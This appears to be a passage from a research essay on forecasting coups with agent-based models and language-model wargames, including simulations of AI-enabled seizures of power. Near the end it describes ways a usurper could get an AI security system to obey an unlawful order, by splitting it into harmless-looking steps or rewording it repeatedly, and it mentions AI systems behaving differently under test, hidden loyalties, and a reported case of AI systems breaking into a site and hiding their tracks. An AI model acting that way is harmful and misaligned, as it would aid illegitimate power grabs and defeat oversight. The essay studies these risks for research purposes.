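All of this assumes that only the leader has useful machines. Davidson and colleagues think a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to powerful AI, because different groups could keep each other in check. They therefore recommend sharing strategic and analytical AI systems with the public where possible, and otherwise with legislators from several parties, auditors, journalists and others. They also want defenders to use AI to find and repair weaknesses in military and government systems before attackers exploit them.

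A legislature with a good AI adviser might notice a plot earlier, and officers might learn within minutes that a claim of widespread support was false. This would matter a lot in the threshold models, where people act on how many others they believe have refused. But advice doesn't stop robots, so if the leader's forces are automated and the opposition's are not, the opposition needs machines of its own or some way to disable the leader's. Either may have bad results. In the simulated revolution with loyal police, making the rebels deadlier turned a failed uprising into anarchy.

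## Have agent-based models forecast political upheaval?

The thresholds in the worked examples of automated armies are invented, but modellers can test whether rules like these describe politics by using them to forecast future events. The US military paid for such a test, although the simulated countries had no AI systems.

### A contest paid for by the Pentagon

In 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which set agent-based and statistical models the same task of forecasting political crises. Ward (2012), whose team was one of the original contestants, describes a large group of computer and social scientists working to warn the staffs of America's regional military commands about coming instability. The Office of Naval Research later took over the funding, according to Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?*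 (2013), on the forecasters' own blog. In 2011 the magazine WIRED criticised ICEWS for missing the Arab Spring. The system covered only Asia at the time, which excuses the miss but leaves unknown whether it would have forecast the uprisings.

The programme sorted instability into five categories, one of which, "domestic political crisis", proved hard to define. Some of the modellers later suggested replacing it with "destabilizing protest", meaning mostly non-violent unrest serious enough to get the attention of senior American officials. A forecaster's score depends on such definitions, because somebody has to decide whether the forecast event happened.

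Sean O'Brien of DARPA published an overview of the ICEWS programme and its first two phases in 2010, according to *ICEWS Publications*, a list kept by the main contractor, Lockheed Martin. Ward calls the forecasts "highly accurate", but Ward was a contestant, and the forecasts came from a mixture of models. Few public scores separate the agent-based models from the statistical ones, so praise for the whole system is weak evidence about either kind.

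### A country with 2,146 inhabitants

Ian Lustick, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, builds agent-based models of particular countries. To build the model in *An Agent-Based Model of Counterfactual Opportunities for Reducing Atrocities in Syria, 2011-2014* (2017), Lustick, Garces and McCauley redrew the map of Syria so that each region's area was proportional to its population, then divided it into 2,146 agents, each representing roughly 10,000 people. They put the most influential agents in the big cities and used satellite measurements of night-time lights to place the less influential ones.

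Each agent holds several identities, such as Sunni, Arab, poor, or member of a tribe, and displays one at a time. At every step it may display a different identity, replace one it holds, or do nothing. Its choice depends on the identities its neighbours display, with influential neighbours counting for more, and on general signals about which identities are currently an advantage. This is close to Kuran's distinction between private and public preferences, but with dozens of possible loyalties instead of two.

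The program then treats the largest identity in a territory as dominant and sorts the other groups into four lower levels according to how much their members overlap with the levels above. For example, suppose the ruling party is the biggest group in a country. If most army officers also belong to the party, the army is an "incumbent" group. Merchants, many of whom are reserve officers, belong to the "regime" level, and farmers who share identities with the merchants belong to the "system" level. A border minority that shares nothing with any of them is "nonsystem". Dominant groups can lobby or use violence, incumbent groups can lobby, regime groups can protest, and system and nonsystem groups can use violence.

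The program recalculates these levels at every step, so a group can lose its place simply because its members start displaying another identity. This is a sensible way to represent a slow loss of support, but it suits a coup less well. An army in the model is an identity that agents take up or drop, so the model can't represent a colonel ordering the president's arrest.

Every run includes random disturbances, so outcomes vary, and the modeller estimates a probability by counting how often an outcome occurs. If the government falls in 60 of 500 runs, the forecast is 12 percent, with a margin of about three points either way from chance alone. More runs would shrink that margin but would not correct an error in the model's rules.

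### Thailand in a quiet year

Thailand looks well suited to testing such a model, because its army overthrew the government in September 2006 and again in May 2014. In *From Theory to Simulation*, Lustick, Alcorn and colleagues forecast significant political events there for August 2010 to July 2011. In *VirThai*, Alcorn, Garces and Hicken made similar forecasts for 2011, based on large batches of simulated futures.

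Both periods fall between the two coups. A model that put the chance of a coup near zero would have been right, but so would a guess based only on the fact that most years have no coup. The forecasts may have been accurate on other matters, such as the mid-2011 election that brought Yingluck Shinawatra to power, but they can't show whether the model would have predicted a coup. To test that, Lustick and colleagues would have needed forecasts from early 2006 or early 2014, or forecasts for many countries at once.

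The modelers argue that simulation has an advantage over statistics because they can trace any simulated event back through the steps that led to it. This is true and useful for generating ideas, but the trace only explains why the event happened in the model. In the real country, the same event may have happened through different steps.

They also checked their models regularly. The University of Pennsylvania's *V-SAFT Verification & Validation Report*, named after Lustick's forecasting software, covers six quarterly reviews between August 2012 and December 2013. It reports that two country specialists found the approach compelling, but one of them, Allen Hicken, co-authored the *VirThai* paper, so his opinion was not independent. Outsiders would also struggle to rerun the Thai forecasts, since a public catalogue of agent-based models lists no code for Lustick and colleagues' paper.

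### The statistical benchmark

Ward also co-wrote *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, which is the best available standard for comparison because it gives its method, its scores and a dated list of predictions. It forecasts cases in which a leader gains or loses office in breach of the state's own rules. There were 45 such changes between March 2001 and March 2014. About 35 percent were classic military coups, and 38 percent followed mass protests. Powell and Thyne's dataset has 16 coups for almost the same period, and 15 of them fit this definition. The definition excludes self-coups because the leader stays in office.

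The method separates two questions. The first is whether a country is at risk at all, which Sweden, for practical purposes, is not. The second is how likely a change is this month if the country is at risk. The forecast is the product of the two answers:

monthly probability = (probability that the country is at risk) × (monthly hazard if it is)

If a country has a 50 percent chance of being at risk, and a 2 percent chance of upheaval that month if it is, its forecast is 1 percent. The first probability depends mostly on slow-changing traits such as wealth and repression. To estimate the second, the forecasters mostly used monthly counts of protests, threats and clashes that computers had extracted from news reports for ICEWS.

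They built seven models of this kind, each around a theme such as protest, finance or unrest spreading from neighbouring countries. They fitted the models to data up to December 2009, used the next 28 months to weight them in a combined forecast, and tested that forecast on May 2012 to March 2014. The model of unrest spreading from neighbours received 68 percent of the weight, the internal conflict model 29 percent, and the other five shared the rest.

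The combined forecast was right for 99.2 percent of country-months in the test period. But only 8 of the 3,772 country-months contained an irregular change, so forecasting "no" every time would have been right 99.8 percent of the time. High accuracy is easy to reach when events are this rare, which is a good reason to be wary of claims about ICEWS's accuracy.

A better measure is the chance that the forecast ranks a random month with an event above a random month without one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect forecast 1. The combined forecast scored 0.839, so on average a month with an event ranked below about 600 of the 3,764 months without one. Over whole years, the score rose to 0.959. With a fixed cut-off for raising an alarm, the forecasters caught about a quarter of the events, and about half of their alarms fell within six months of an event.

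### One hit and what it was worth

On 8 May 2014 the forecasters submitted predictions for April to September, using data up to March. The Thai army seized power on 22 May. The same day, Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014) declared "So much for our inability to forecast", because Thailand was fourth on the list.

A reader commented that the forecast gave Thailand a 9 percent probability, and so a 91 percent chance that nothing would happen. Andreas Beger, one of the forecasters, answered that 9 percent was about 50 times the base rate. But that base rate was for one month, and the forecast covered six. Over the same period, Thailand's risk was about nine times the average, which is still a respectable warning. The reader also objected that anyone who reads The Economist could have listed the likely countries, and that objection is harder to answer.

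A later version of the forecasts, based on revised data, ranks Thailand fifth with 6 percent. Ukraine leads with 28 percent, followed by Bosnia and Herzegovina with 19 and Yemen with 10. Ukraine elected its next president that May, but an event with a 28 percent chance usually doesn't happen. The probabilities for the top 20 countries add up to about 1.2, so the forecasters expected roughly one irregular change among them. The Thai coup was therefore about as much success as the forecasts implied, but one event isn't enough to show whether the 6 percent forecast was well judged or lucky.

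Combining the models raised the score slightly, from 0.820 for the best single model to 0.839. The test had only eight events, and the difference would vanish if one of them had ranked about 570 places lower among the quiet months. When the forecasters scored whole years, the protest model alone (0.986) beat the combination (0.959), even though it had received less than 1 percent of the weight. Combining is still sensible, since nobody knew beforehand which model would do best. The averaging method could also include forecasts from an agent-based model, but all seven models here were statistical, so this exercise can't show whether one would have added anything.

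### Many models, one past

The same forecasters later ran into a problem that affects agent-based models even more. In January 2015 Yemen's president, Abd-Rabbu Mansour Hadi, resigned under pressure from the Houthi rebels who had taken the capital, and by March he had fled to Saudi Arabia. The forecasters had published a list of seven countries that they expected to account for half of all irregular changes between January and June 2015, and a further 25 that they expected to raise the share to three quarters. Yemen ranked 33rd, one place below the last country listed, though it had ranked third in their forecasts for mid-2014.

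Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) describes three changes the forecasters had made. They had added data from the 1990s, adjusted their models accordingly, and corrected a figure for the share of Yemenis shut out of power. The old figure was an estimate of about 20 percent for years the source didn't cover, and the new one was the last recorded value, zero, carried forward. Yemen ranked high only if they undid all three changes, so the better forecast depended partly on a number they had good reason to distrust.

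Both versions were reasonable models of the same history. The past is difficult to use as a test because models that match it equally well can predict different futures. Suppose, for example, that we record whether a country had an upheaval in each of ten years. There are 1,024 possible records. A program with no information about politics generates a coin flip for each year, with a new sequence for every setting. A modeller who tried 10,000 settings would find about ten that matched the country's history perfectly. About five of those would predict an upheaval in the eleventh year, and the rest would predict calm.

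An agent-based model is much more informative than a series of coin tosses because its rules exclude many histories. But a modeller can adjust its many settings, such as how far people can see, how they weigh risk and how quickly they copy each other, until the output looks right. Chenoweth and colleagues, for instance, chose several of their settings to match 110 real campaigns. Quite different rules can also give the same output. A model in which people are content and one in which they hide their anger, as Kuran describes, can both produce a calm public. Similarly, a model in which machines obey plotters and one in which they refuse can fit past coups equally well, because no past coup involved such machines.

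The usual remedy is to hold back some of the data, as the leadership forecasters did with their last two years. This works only once, because a modeller who sees the test result, changes the model and tests it again on the same years has started fitting those years too. Publishing forecasts before the event avoids this problem. In *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, Ward and Beger (2017) describe making such forecasts regularly from 2014 onwards. In 2015 they issued new ones every month, each within two weeks of the start of its six-month window.

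The Syria model shows how easily modellers can build real events into a simulation. Lustick, Garces and McCauley introduced rebel groups on roughly the dates when the real ones appeared, and kept adjusting group sizes using ICEWS event counts. The standard runs therefore resemble the real war partly because the modellers kept adjusting them to match it. To test whether united Western support for the Free Syrian Army in 2011 would have helped, they gave that group a boost and stopped adjusting it. Some of the difference between these runs and the standard ones may therefore come from the missing adjustments rather than the support.

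Their results were also unstable. With Western support, the Syrian state ended up significantly smaller than in the matching standard run 21.5 percent of the time and significantly larger 14 percent of the time. The modellers acknowledge that small changes at the start often produced very different outcomes. Critics attacked the study, which was written for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, and "especially derided" the agent-based model, according to Good Authority's *How political science can shed light on the Holocaust Museum's Syria report*. Some of the criticism was unfair to a pilot project, but a model this sensitive could hardly show a government which policy to choose.

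### Where forecasting stands now

Lustick still supports simulation. In *The simulation manifesto* (2021), he and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for studying how well experts predict, argue against relying on data alone to forecast world politics. Their main example is a model of Bangladesh that supported American policymaking in the summer of 2013, before the country's election. They treat actual history as one draw from many possible histories.

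Running a model many times is a sound way to think about chance, but it makes the model hard to refute, since almost any outcome will turn up in some run. A long series of dated probabilities that someone can score would solve this, but Lustick's country models do not yet have such a public record. The modellers published their Bangladesh data and scripts, but the University of Pennsylvania's *Replication Materials for “The simulation manifesto”* warns that nobody can reproduce the exact results without additional infrastructure.

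Statistical forecasting has continued, with mixed success. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari (2022) observed that their field had focused almost entirely on armed conflicts such as civil wars, and that attempts to forecast mainly unarmed conflicts had not yet produced a working model. They built a model to forecast both kinds. Forecasting unarmed conflicts matters for the study of seizures of power because many seizures depend on crowds and on soldiers who refuse to fire.

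AI systems now forecast political upheaval too. The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (May 2026) reported that a new AI forecasting system at RAND put the chance of regime collapse or replacement in Iran by the end of the year at 20 percent, higher than many experts would have estimated. The system had no access to classified intelligence. Like the 9 percent forecast for Thailand, this one will mean little until dozens of others can be scored alongside it.

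Even a forecaster with an excellent record might miss an approaching AI-enabled coup. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, which presents statistical models tested on 150 countries between 1980 and 2024, identifies a government's shrinking ability to pay its soldiers as a leading signal. Machines don't draw a salary, so in a country with an automated army, the risk of a coup could grow without that signal appearing.

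## Can language models play the parts?

Agent-based models can repeat a scenario thousands of times, while human players invent moves that no programmer thought of. Researchers have recently tried to combine both advantages by having language models play the parts, since they answer in free text and can replay a scenario as often as needed.

### A persona, a record and a question

A language model continues the text it is given, so turning one into a player mostly means writing that text. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, a free program that does this. For each player, it sends a language model the record of events so far, a short description of the character (a persona), and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" The reply is the player's move. Players can have separate records, so one can know things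 the others don't.

In the scenario where the head of government orders a security system to lock out the legislature, the program would query a language model once as her, once as the general and once as the judge. The same model could play all three. For a cabinet, a designated leader then merges the members' answers into a joint decision.

Snow Globe's "control" agent stands in for the facilitator. It collects the moves and has a language model write a story of what happens over the next month, or whatever period the game uses. Real crises also contain events that no leader ordered, such as riots, and Hogan and Brennen could get these by adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the instructions. The method needs no dice or written odds, so an outcome such as whether the doors open for the judge depends on the text that the language model generates.

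When the adjudication goes wrong, the story usually repeats itself or includes plans that no player made. Hogan and Brennen still consider hallucination, a language model's tendency to invent plausible things, essential to the method, because an adjudicator limited to known facts couldn't generate what happens next.

Language models are attractive as players because they are faster and cheaper than people. A short exercise about an AI accident takes a small group of people twenty minutes or more, while Snow Globe runs it in under a minute on a consumer graphics card. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* puts the cost of a typical American analytical wargame at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars.

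Hogan and Brennen used the speed to run one fictional crisis 60 times. Two countries want the same province, and each leader is either a "dove", who must avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk", who may fight for it. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 with one hawk, and 14 of 20 with two hawks. The increase from 4 to 14 is very unlikely to be chance, but a gap at least as large as the one between 1 and 4 would appear about one time in three even if the personas made no difference. Hogan and Brennen warn readers not to take the raw frequencies too seriously, but think repeated runs can show how a leader's personality affects the outcome.

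### Officers with opinions instead of thresholds

The same method works for crowds. Instead of using the threshold formula, a modeller could describe each officer in words, such as a captain with two children who owes his promotion to the general, and ask a language model whether the captain obeys. This is much slower than arithmetic. Simulating a thousand nights with 5,000 officers who each decide 20 times would take 100 million answers, or about three years of computing at one answer a second, though many machines could share the work.

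It matters more whether the officers would resemble people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that language models often reproduce the overall spread of human answers in experiments on trust, fairness and cooperation. But more capable models tend to vary less in their answers, and some studies found them more cooperative and altruistic than people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that in repeated games among networked players, groups of language models cooperated much as human groups do, but the individual models did not behave like individual people.

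That could be good enough for an opinion poll, but a cascade depends on the individuals. In Granovetter's model, riots could also stall when people's thresholds varied too little. A simulated army whose officers are slightly too alike could hold together in every run for that reason alone.

Simulated citizens may also be too easy to persuade. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) compares the reasons real people gave for liking or rejecting product ideas with reasons that language models produced on their behalf. One person doubted that plant-based ingredients could give enough protection, whereas a simulated respondent could count the natural ingredients in the product's favour because its description presented them as a benefit. If simulated citizens responded the same way to a usurper's first broadcast, which might claim that the army had acted to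 save the constitution, they would repeat that justification to the researcher.

### Playing with people, and against them

Snow Globe lets a human play any role, and its developers have tried this with the CIA. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in April 2025 in which six people worked through a geopolitical crisis, each with an AI assistant whose persona they had picked from a list that included "Pacifist" and "Aggressor". The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three quarters said the assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Three quarters of six isn't a whole number, so perhaps only four players answered. The game tested language models as assistants, so it doesn't show how well they would play a person's role themselves.

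*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports a wargame that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025, in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives faced an off-the-shelf ChatGPT 4.0 playing Russia. The game's five turns covered about a day. In the scenario, Russia has anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, with a naval escort. ChatGPT's instructions were to weigh Russia's goals, the influence of its institutions and a penalty for the risks of escalation, then produce one national decision per turn.

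The simulated Russia was a proper opponent for the attachés. When Norway tried to board the platform, it blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage and began deniable underwater operations. It also made up a legal basis for being there. The attachés then argued among themselves about how to answer that claim, which is much what a real adversary would want.

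But the Russia specialists who reviewed the game thought the simulated Russia was too sensible. It never made a direct nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion, and one expert called it logical and measured. Wolfe blames the escalation penalty, which rewarded caution, and the large amount of reasonable prose in language models' training data. The instructions also described Russia as a set of weighted institutions and gave no guidance on how Vladimir Putin personally takes risks.

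That last gap would ruin a game about a coup, because a self-coup often begins with one person's fear of losing office, which a weighted list of ministries can't represent. Wolfe suggests writing a separate profile of the leader, with triggers and a tolerance for risk, and making the AI filter every decision through it. This would probably help, but whoever writes the profile would decide how desperate the leader is. The exercise also happened only once, with no human team playing Russia for comparison, and OpenAI had already replaced that version of ChatGPT with better ones.

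### Why simulated leaders go to war

Two years earlier, the complaint was the opposite. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) describes a wargame in which all five language models escalated, sometimes to nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer.

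Also in 2024, researchers put 107 national security experts through a fictional US-China crisis and compared their teams with teams simulated by language models. According to the summary in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the simulated teams were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded. Those models are now obsolete, but the conclusion has persisted.

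Payne's own game, described in *Shall we play a game?* (Payne 2026), used the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear powers, could announce one thing and do another, and kept a memory of moves that had shocked them. They produced about 760,000 words of reasoning and often used deception and intimidation. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games.

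League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected to see the same when they set up a border crisis between two nuclear states, Red and Blue. The players set their own goals and could do anything they could describe. They avoided war, but only after some nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, the players still avoided war, without any demonstrations. Nuclear war followed only when Red received the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

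Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blamed escalation on training texts, which contain much more about deterrence and coercion than about backing down. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives cause it. They played only a few runs of each version, and their game also differed from Payne's by letting players make any move instead of choosing from a menu, so they admit that they can't tell which change made the difference.

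A bigger experiment suggests that both explanations are partly right. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 games, with 20 for each combination of four language models and four sets of rules. War broke out in 65 percent of the basic games, 81 percent of those with more countries, and 42.5 percent of those in which the players could communicate. It broke out in every game whose players were told that it would last exactly ten periods, presumably because nobody can punish an attack in the last period, which removes the reason for restraint in the period before, and so on back to the start. The choice of model also mattered. GPT-5 fought in about 77 of its 80 games, while the other three models fought in about 64 percent of theirs.

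This is a concern for anyone writing a coup scenario, because a line such as "your goal is to remain in office" could determine most of what follows, even though it looks like background. Human players have the same problem in Intelligence Rising, whose rules make winning the goal, but people also have other motives, such as not wanting to look cruel in front of colleagues.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has frontier language models compete in simplified versions of the AI races that many of the human exercises simulate. It first checks that the models can recall the rules, track the state of the game and work out the result. Compared with published results for people, the models' strategies were extreme and less varied. The paper uses the human results as a reference and doesn't present the models as replacements for people.

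### Five ways to fail

*Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists five failure modes of wargames that use language models: decision laundering, adjudication opacity, role collapse, escalation through adjudication, and failure of strategic imagination. The experiments above include examples of most of them.

Decision laundering requires an official who already has a plan. Suppose a minister who already wants emergency powers learns that simulated rivals fought in 14 of 20 runs, and tells parliament that the computer has found a 70 percent risk of war. The minister has presented a preference as a finding, and will probably leave Hogan and Brennen's warning about raw frequencies out of the speech.

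Adjudication in Snow Globe can be opaque. When the control agent adds plans that no player made, the story still reads smoothly, so readers will notice only if they compare it with the players' actual moves. In the Arctic exercise, the players' reasoning was also opaque. ChatGPT had to give a short rationale each turn, but it mostly described what the move achieved without explaining why Russia had preferred it to something else.

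The simulated Russia's measured behavior is also an example of role collapse, in which the language model slips out of character and into its default manner. Escalation through adjudication may explain the one war between two doves. Both leaders had instructions to avoid war at all costs, so the adjudicator's story probably started the fighting. As for strategic imagination, the simulated Russia at one point proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which served no Russian purpose that Wolfe could identify.

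Several of these problems arise because language models can write both what a player attempts and what then happens. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) measured one consequence with Diplomacy, a board game in which players move armies and fleets simultaneously. An AI player made plans inside a language model's version of the game, and the researchers replayed its orders in the real game engine. When the language model had to guess the other players' moves, it predicted more success than the plans achieved in the real game. Letting the AI player choose from a longer list of candidate moves raised the predicted gain but not the real one, since a longer list offers more chances to pick a move that the language model overrates.

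Nothing like a chess engine exists for checking coup plans. If a researcher or a plotter had a language model rank a hundred ways to seize a capital, the top-ranked plan would tend to be one whose weaknesses the model had missed.

One remedy is to have conventional software do some of the adjudication instead of the language model. Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory, has been connecting language models to a simulation program that the US military already uses, so that the program can work out the effects of weapons. This is harder for politics, because no program can predict how a constitutional court will rule. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies the practices of human wargame adjudicators to AI systems that grade other AI systems, and those practices would be useful here too. Meanwhile, some seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up adjudication in the 2026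 academic year, according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal.

Matlin argues that nobody should use such games for planning, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the use is safe. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 unclassified studies, nonetheless argues that AI systems are fast approaching expert skill in strategic planning. But a system can plan very well and still be poor at imitating how a frightened colonel would behave.

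### Grudges, and the case for the defence

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that a language model will ever replace a human in matrix games, in which players argue for what their actions should achieve. People are odd players who arrive with a grudge against the facilitator or a fondness for another player, forget things, and play as if the goal were to survive. Cohen also observes that the best designers treat a game as an expensive one-off research project whose ending may matter less than the discussion during play. Generating a thousand endings would not replace that discussion.

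Some of this looks fixable. A persona can include a grudge, and Snow Globe could simulate forgetting by deleting lines from a player's record. Cohen's stronger point is that nobody knows the pattern of what people forget, so nobody would know which lines to delete. This matters for simulating coups because grudges and misremembered promises play a fair part in them.

Defenders of using language models can reply that it is also hard to find suitable people for human games. Generals and senior officials rarely have a free day, and Chinese or Russian players with real connections to their governments are even harder to find, so in practice a consultant plays the enemy. The American exercises on seizures of power had the same trouble casting the usurper's side. A language model with a detailed persona might play the part better than a former official who despises the character.

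CSIS adds that AI makes it easy to write several versions of a scenario, whereas human designers tend towards the worst case, and that researchers can publish the exact instructions so that others can repeat the game. (One of the piece's three writers works for the AI company Scale AI.) League and Dawson, who acknowledge the limits of the present results, want AI players for a similar reason. Controlling for the backgrounds and moods of human players would take more games than even a rich sponsor could pay for.

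I would defend using language models as players more narrowly than CSIS does, as a way to find out which details of a scenario matter before a human group spends an afternoon on them.

### Casting a usurper

Companies train language models to decline harmful requests, which for Claude include requests to help concentrate power illegitimately. A well-trained model may still be willing to play a villain in a game, because the part is fiction. It may also refuse, or play the part gently. Refusal is the lesser problem because the researcher notices it. If the model plays a usurper who asks the court for an opinion and calls for a national dialogue, the run will be complete and readable but the coup will fail, and the researcher may not notice that the model softened the part.

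Brennan and colleagues saw something like this in testing. Answers from Mistral 7B, a small language model, kept leaning towards diplomatic negotiation even when the persona called for something else. The larger GPT-3.5 did so less. The results for Snow Globe's doves and hawks suggest how much such drift could change a game's outcome. If one of two hawks began to play as a dove, war would break out in 4 runs out of 20 instead of 14, and the researcher would still believe that two hawks had been playing.

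The other characters could share the bias. Real plotters look for people whose scruples differ, but if one language model plays the leader, the general, the judge and the chief of police, the same training shapes them all. A hesitant leader, a general with scruples and a brave judge would each make the coup less likely to succeed.

Newer language models may be more willing to threaten and deceive, judging by their behavior in Payne's nuclear game. They also differ from one another. Payne cites an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal, in which Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them, and Claude adapted. A simulated self-coup with Gemini as the president and an OpenAI model as the general might therefore go quite differently with the roles reversed. Researchers could at least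 run the simulation with every assignment of models to roles. Three models can fill three roles in six ways, and a result that holds in all six depends less on which model plays which role.

A language model without safety training wouldn't be a neutral actor either, since that kind of model escalated the most in the 2024 wargame.

### When the AI plays itself

Panda and Reddie argued in War on the Rocks that language models playing wargames provide data about language models, as a warning to people who hope to learn about nuclear crises. In an AI-enabled coup, though, the AI system is one of the participants, so researchers want data about it. If the legislature's security system runs on a language model, that model's response to a simulated order to lock the doors is evidence about the system in a way that its performance in the role of a general could never be.

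This holds only if the system is answering as itself. Asking a language model to imagine what a security system would do produces a story about security systems. A proper test would give the order to the same version as the real system, with the same standing instructions and control over the locks.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) comes fairly close.

It measures the legal risk and moral harm of the military choices language models make in simulated conflicts, which are modelled on places where real ones might break out. However, it is about the conduct of war, and a coup raises the separate question of whether the person giving the order has any right to give it.

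A test of that point could reuse the locked-legislature scenario. In one version, the head of government orders the doors shut before the vote. In a second, she attaches a legal opinion to the order. In a third, she splits the job into steps that look harmless, such as a change to the access list followed by a routine restart of the locks. The test should also include a lawful version, with a credible bomb threat and the speaker's consent, because a system that refuses everything is broken and its owner would soon replace it.

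The number of attempts matters as well. A system that refuses 300 times out of 300 could still have a true obedience rate as high as 1 percent. At that rate, a leader who reworded a request a hundred times would get at least one yes about 63 percent of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. A usurper can exploit the randomness in a system's answers by trying many times, as researchers do when they rerun a game, unless the system reports the first request to somebody outside the plot.

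A harder problem is that a system may behave differently when it is being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports this effect in judgments about war, and a simulated coup is an especially obvious test. Cohen cites a recent case in which OpenAI's AI systems broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI software, and tried to hide their tracks. Cohen takes this as a reason to keep such systems out of wargames. For a game about an AI-enabled coup, it is closer to a reason to include them under close guard, because systems that might behave this way are the ones researchers need to observe.

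Organisers could mix human and AI players, as Snow Globe does. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, Adler had to guess how an AI would answer the president. Organisers could give that role to an actual AI system and leave the president, the general and the judge to people, who would bring their own grudges to the game. The person playing the president could then try flattery, legal arguments or a threat to switch suppliers, and the organisers would have a record of what worked on that version of the system.

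Such a game might well expose a system that is openly loyal to whoever is in charge. It would be much worse at detecting a hidden loyalty, because the person who built it in would have good reason to make the system refuse unlawful orders from anybody else.

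## How far do the results count as evidence?

If a company ends up running the country in a simulation, someone who reports this as a finding might mean only that such an outcome is possible, that a certain mechanism would cause it under certain assumptions, that people in those positions tend to make choices that lead to it, or that it has a particular probability, such as one in five. Evidence that settles one of these claims can be almost worthless for another, and a writer can easily slip from the weakest to the strongest within a paragraph.

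### Possibility

One run can show that something is possible, as long as the facilitator hasn't let anything impossible happen. If the player running the AI company thinks of switching off the legislature's security system remotely, and engineers confirm that such systems have a remote switch, one run is enough to show that the move is possible. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel 2006) describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that federal help after a disaster isn't automatic and has to be formally requested. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, points out that this knowledge wasn't conditional, since the rule was the same outside the game.

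Computer models can also establish that something is possible, often by providing a counterexample. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, families who are content with about a third of their neighbours being like them still end up in sharply segregated districts. The model doesn't explain why any actual city is segregated, but it shows that we can't infer strong prejudice from segregation alone. Similarly, Granovetter's model, in which two nearly identical crowds behave very differently, shows that an army's obedience during a coup doesn't prove its loyalty.

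A run can show that a takeover is possible, but this is limited evidence because so many things are possible. Officials who find a takeover by a company absurd, as many players of Intelligence Rising did, might learn a lot from one run in which they can find no flaw. People who already take the danger seriously would learn almost nothing from the same run, and it shouldn't make them more worried.

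### Mechanisms under stated assumptions

Agent-based models are at their best here. Take the invented armies whose units refuse an order once enough others have refused, and let d be the number of further units that each refusal brings in when every unit is human. Apart from some luck in small armies, the cascade dies out once the machines' share of the force passes

1 − 1/d

which is half the force if d is 2 and three quarters if d is 4. This is true in the way that arithmetic is true. Whether any real army works like this is a separate question, and the formula has nothing to offer on it.

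Epstein (2008) defends this kind of work in *Why Model?*. When people ask whether he can validate his models, he asks whether they can validate theirs. Anyone who imagines how a war or an epidemic would unfold is running a model in their head, where nobody can inspect its assumptions or check them for contradictions. Epstein lists sixteen reasons other than prediction for writing a model down, including finding out which data to collect and bounding the range of plausible outcomes. His argument works well against someone who trusts their own intuition over a model, but less well against someone who distrusts both.

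A sceptic can point out that a model may reproduce past coups for the wrong reasons. Writing about models of things like nuclear waste sites, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that a statement can be proved true only in a closed system, where nothing outside can interfere. Their example is a promise to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. If it rains and the author is out because her mother has died, the promise was sincere but incomplete. If she is at home revising, you can't conclude that it is raining, since she may have decided to work through a sunny day.

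Every model needs extra assumptions to make it run, and two wrong ones can cancel each other out unnoticed. This matters more for AI-enabled coups than for most subjects. A model might exaggerate both officers' scruples and how easily a leader can frighten them back into line, and the two errors might offset each other almost exactly for every coup since 1950. If the modeller then replaces half the officers with machines that have no scruples and no fear, the results depend on how large each error was, which the model's good match with history did not reveal.

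Oreskes and colleagues accept that a match with observations confirms a model to some degree, and that more varied matches confirm it more. They object to the word "validated" because it sounds like a yes-or-no verdict. They also describe a fit obtained by repeated adjustment as "forced empirical adequacy", a phrase that suits the Syria model, which its modellers kept correcting towards the real war.

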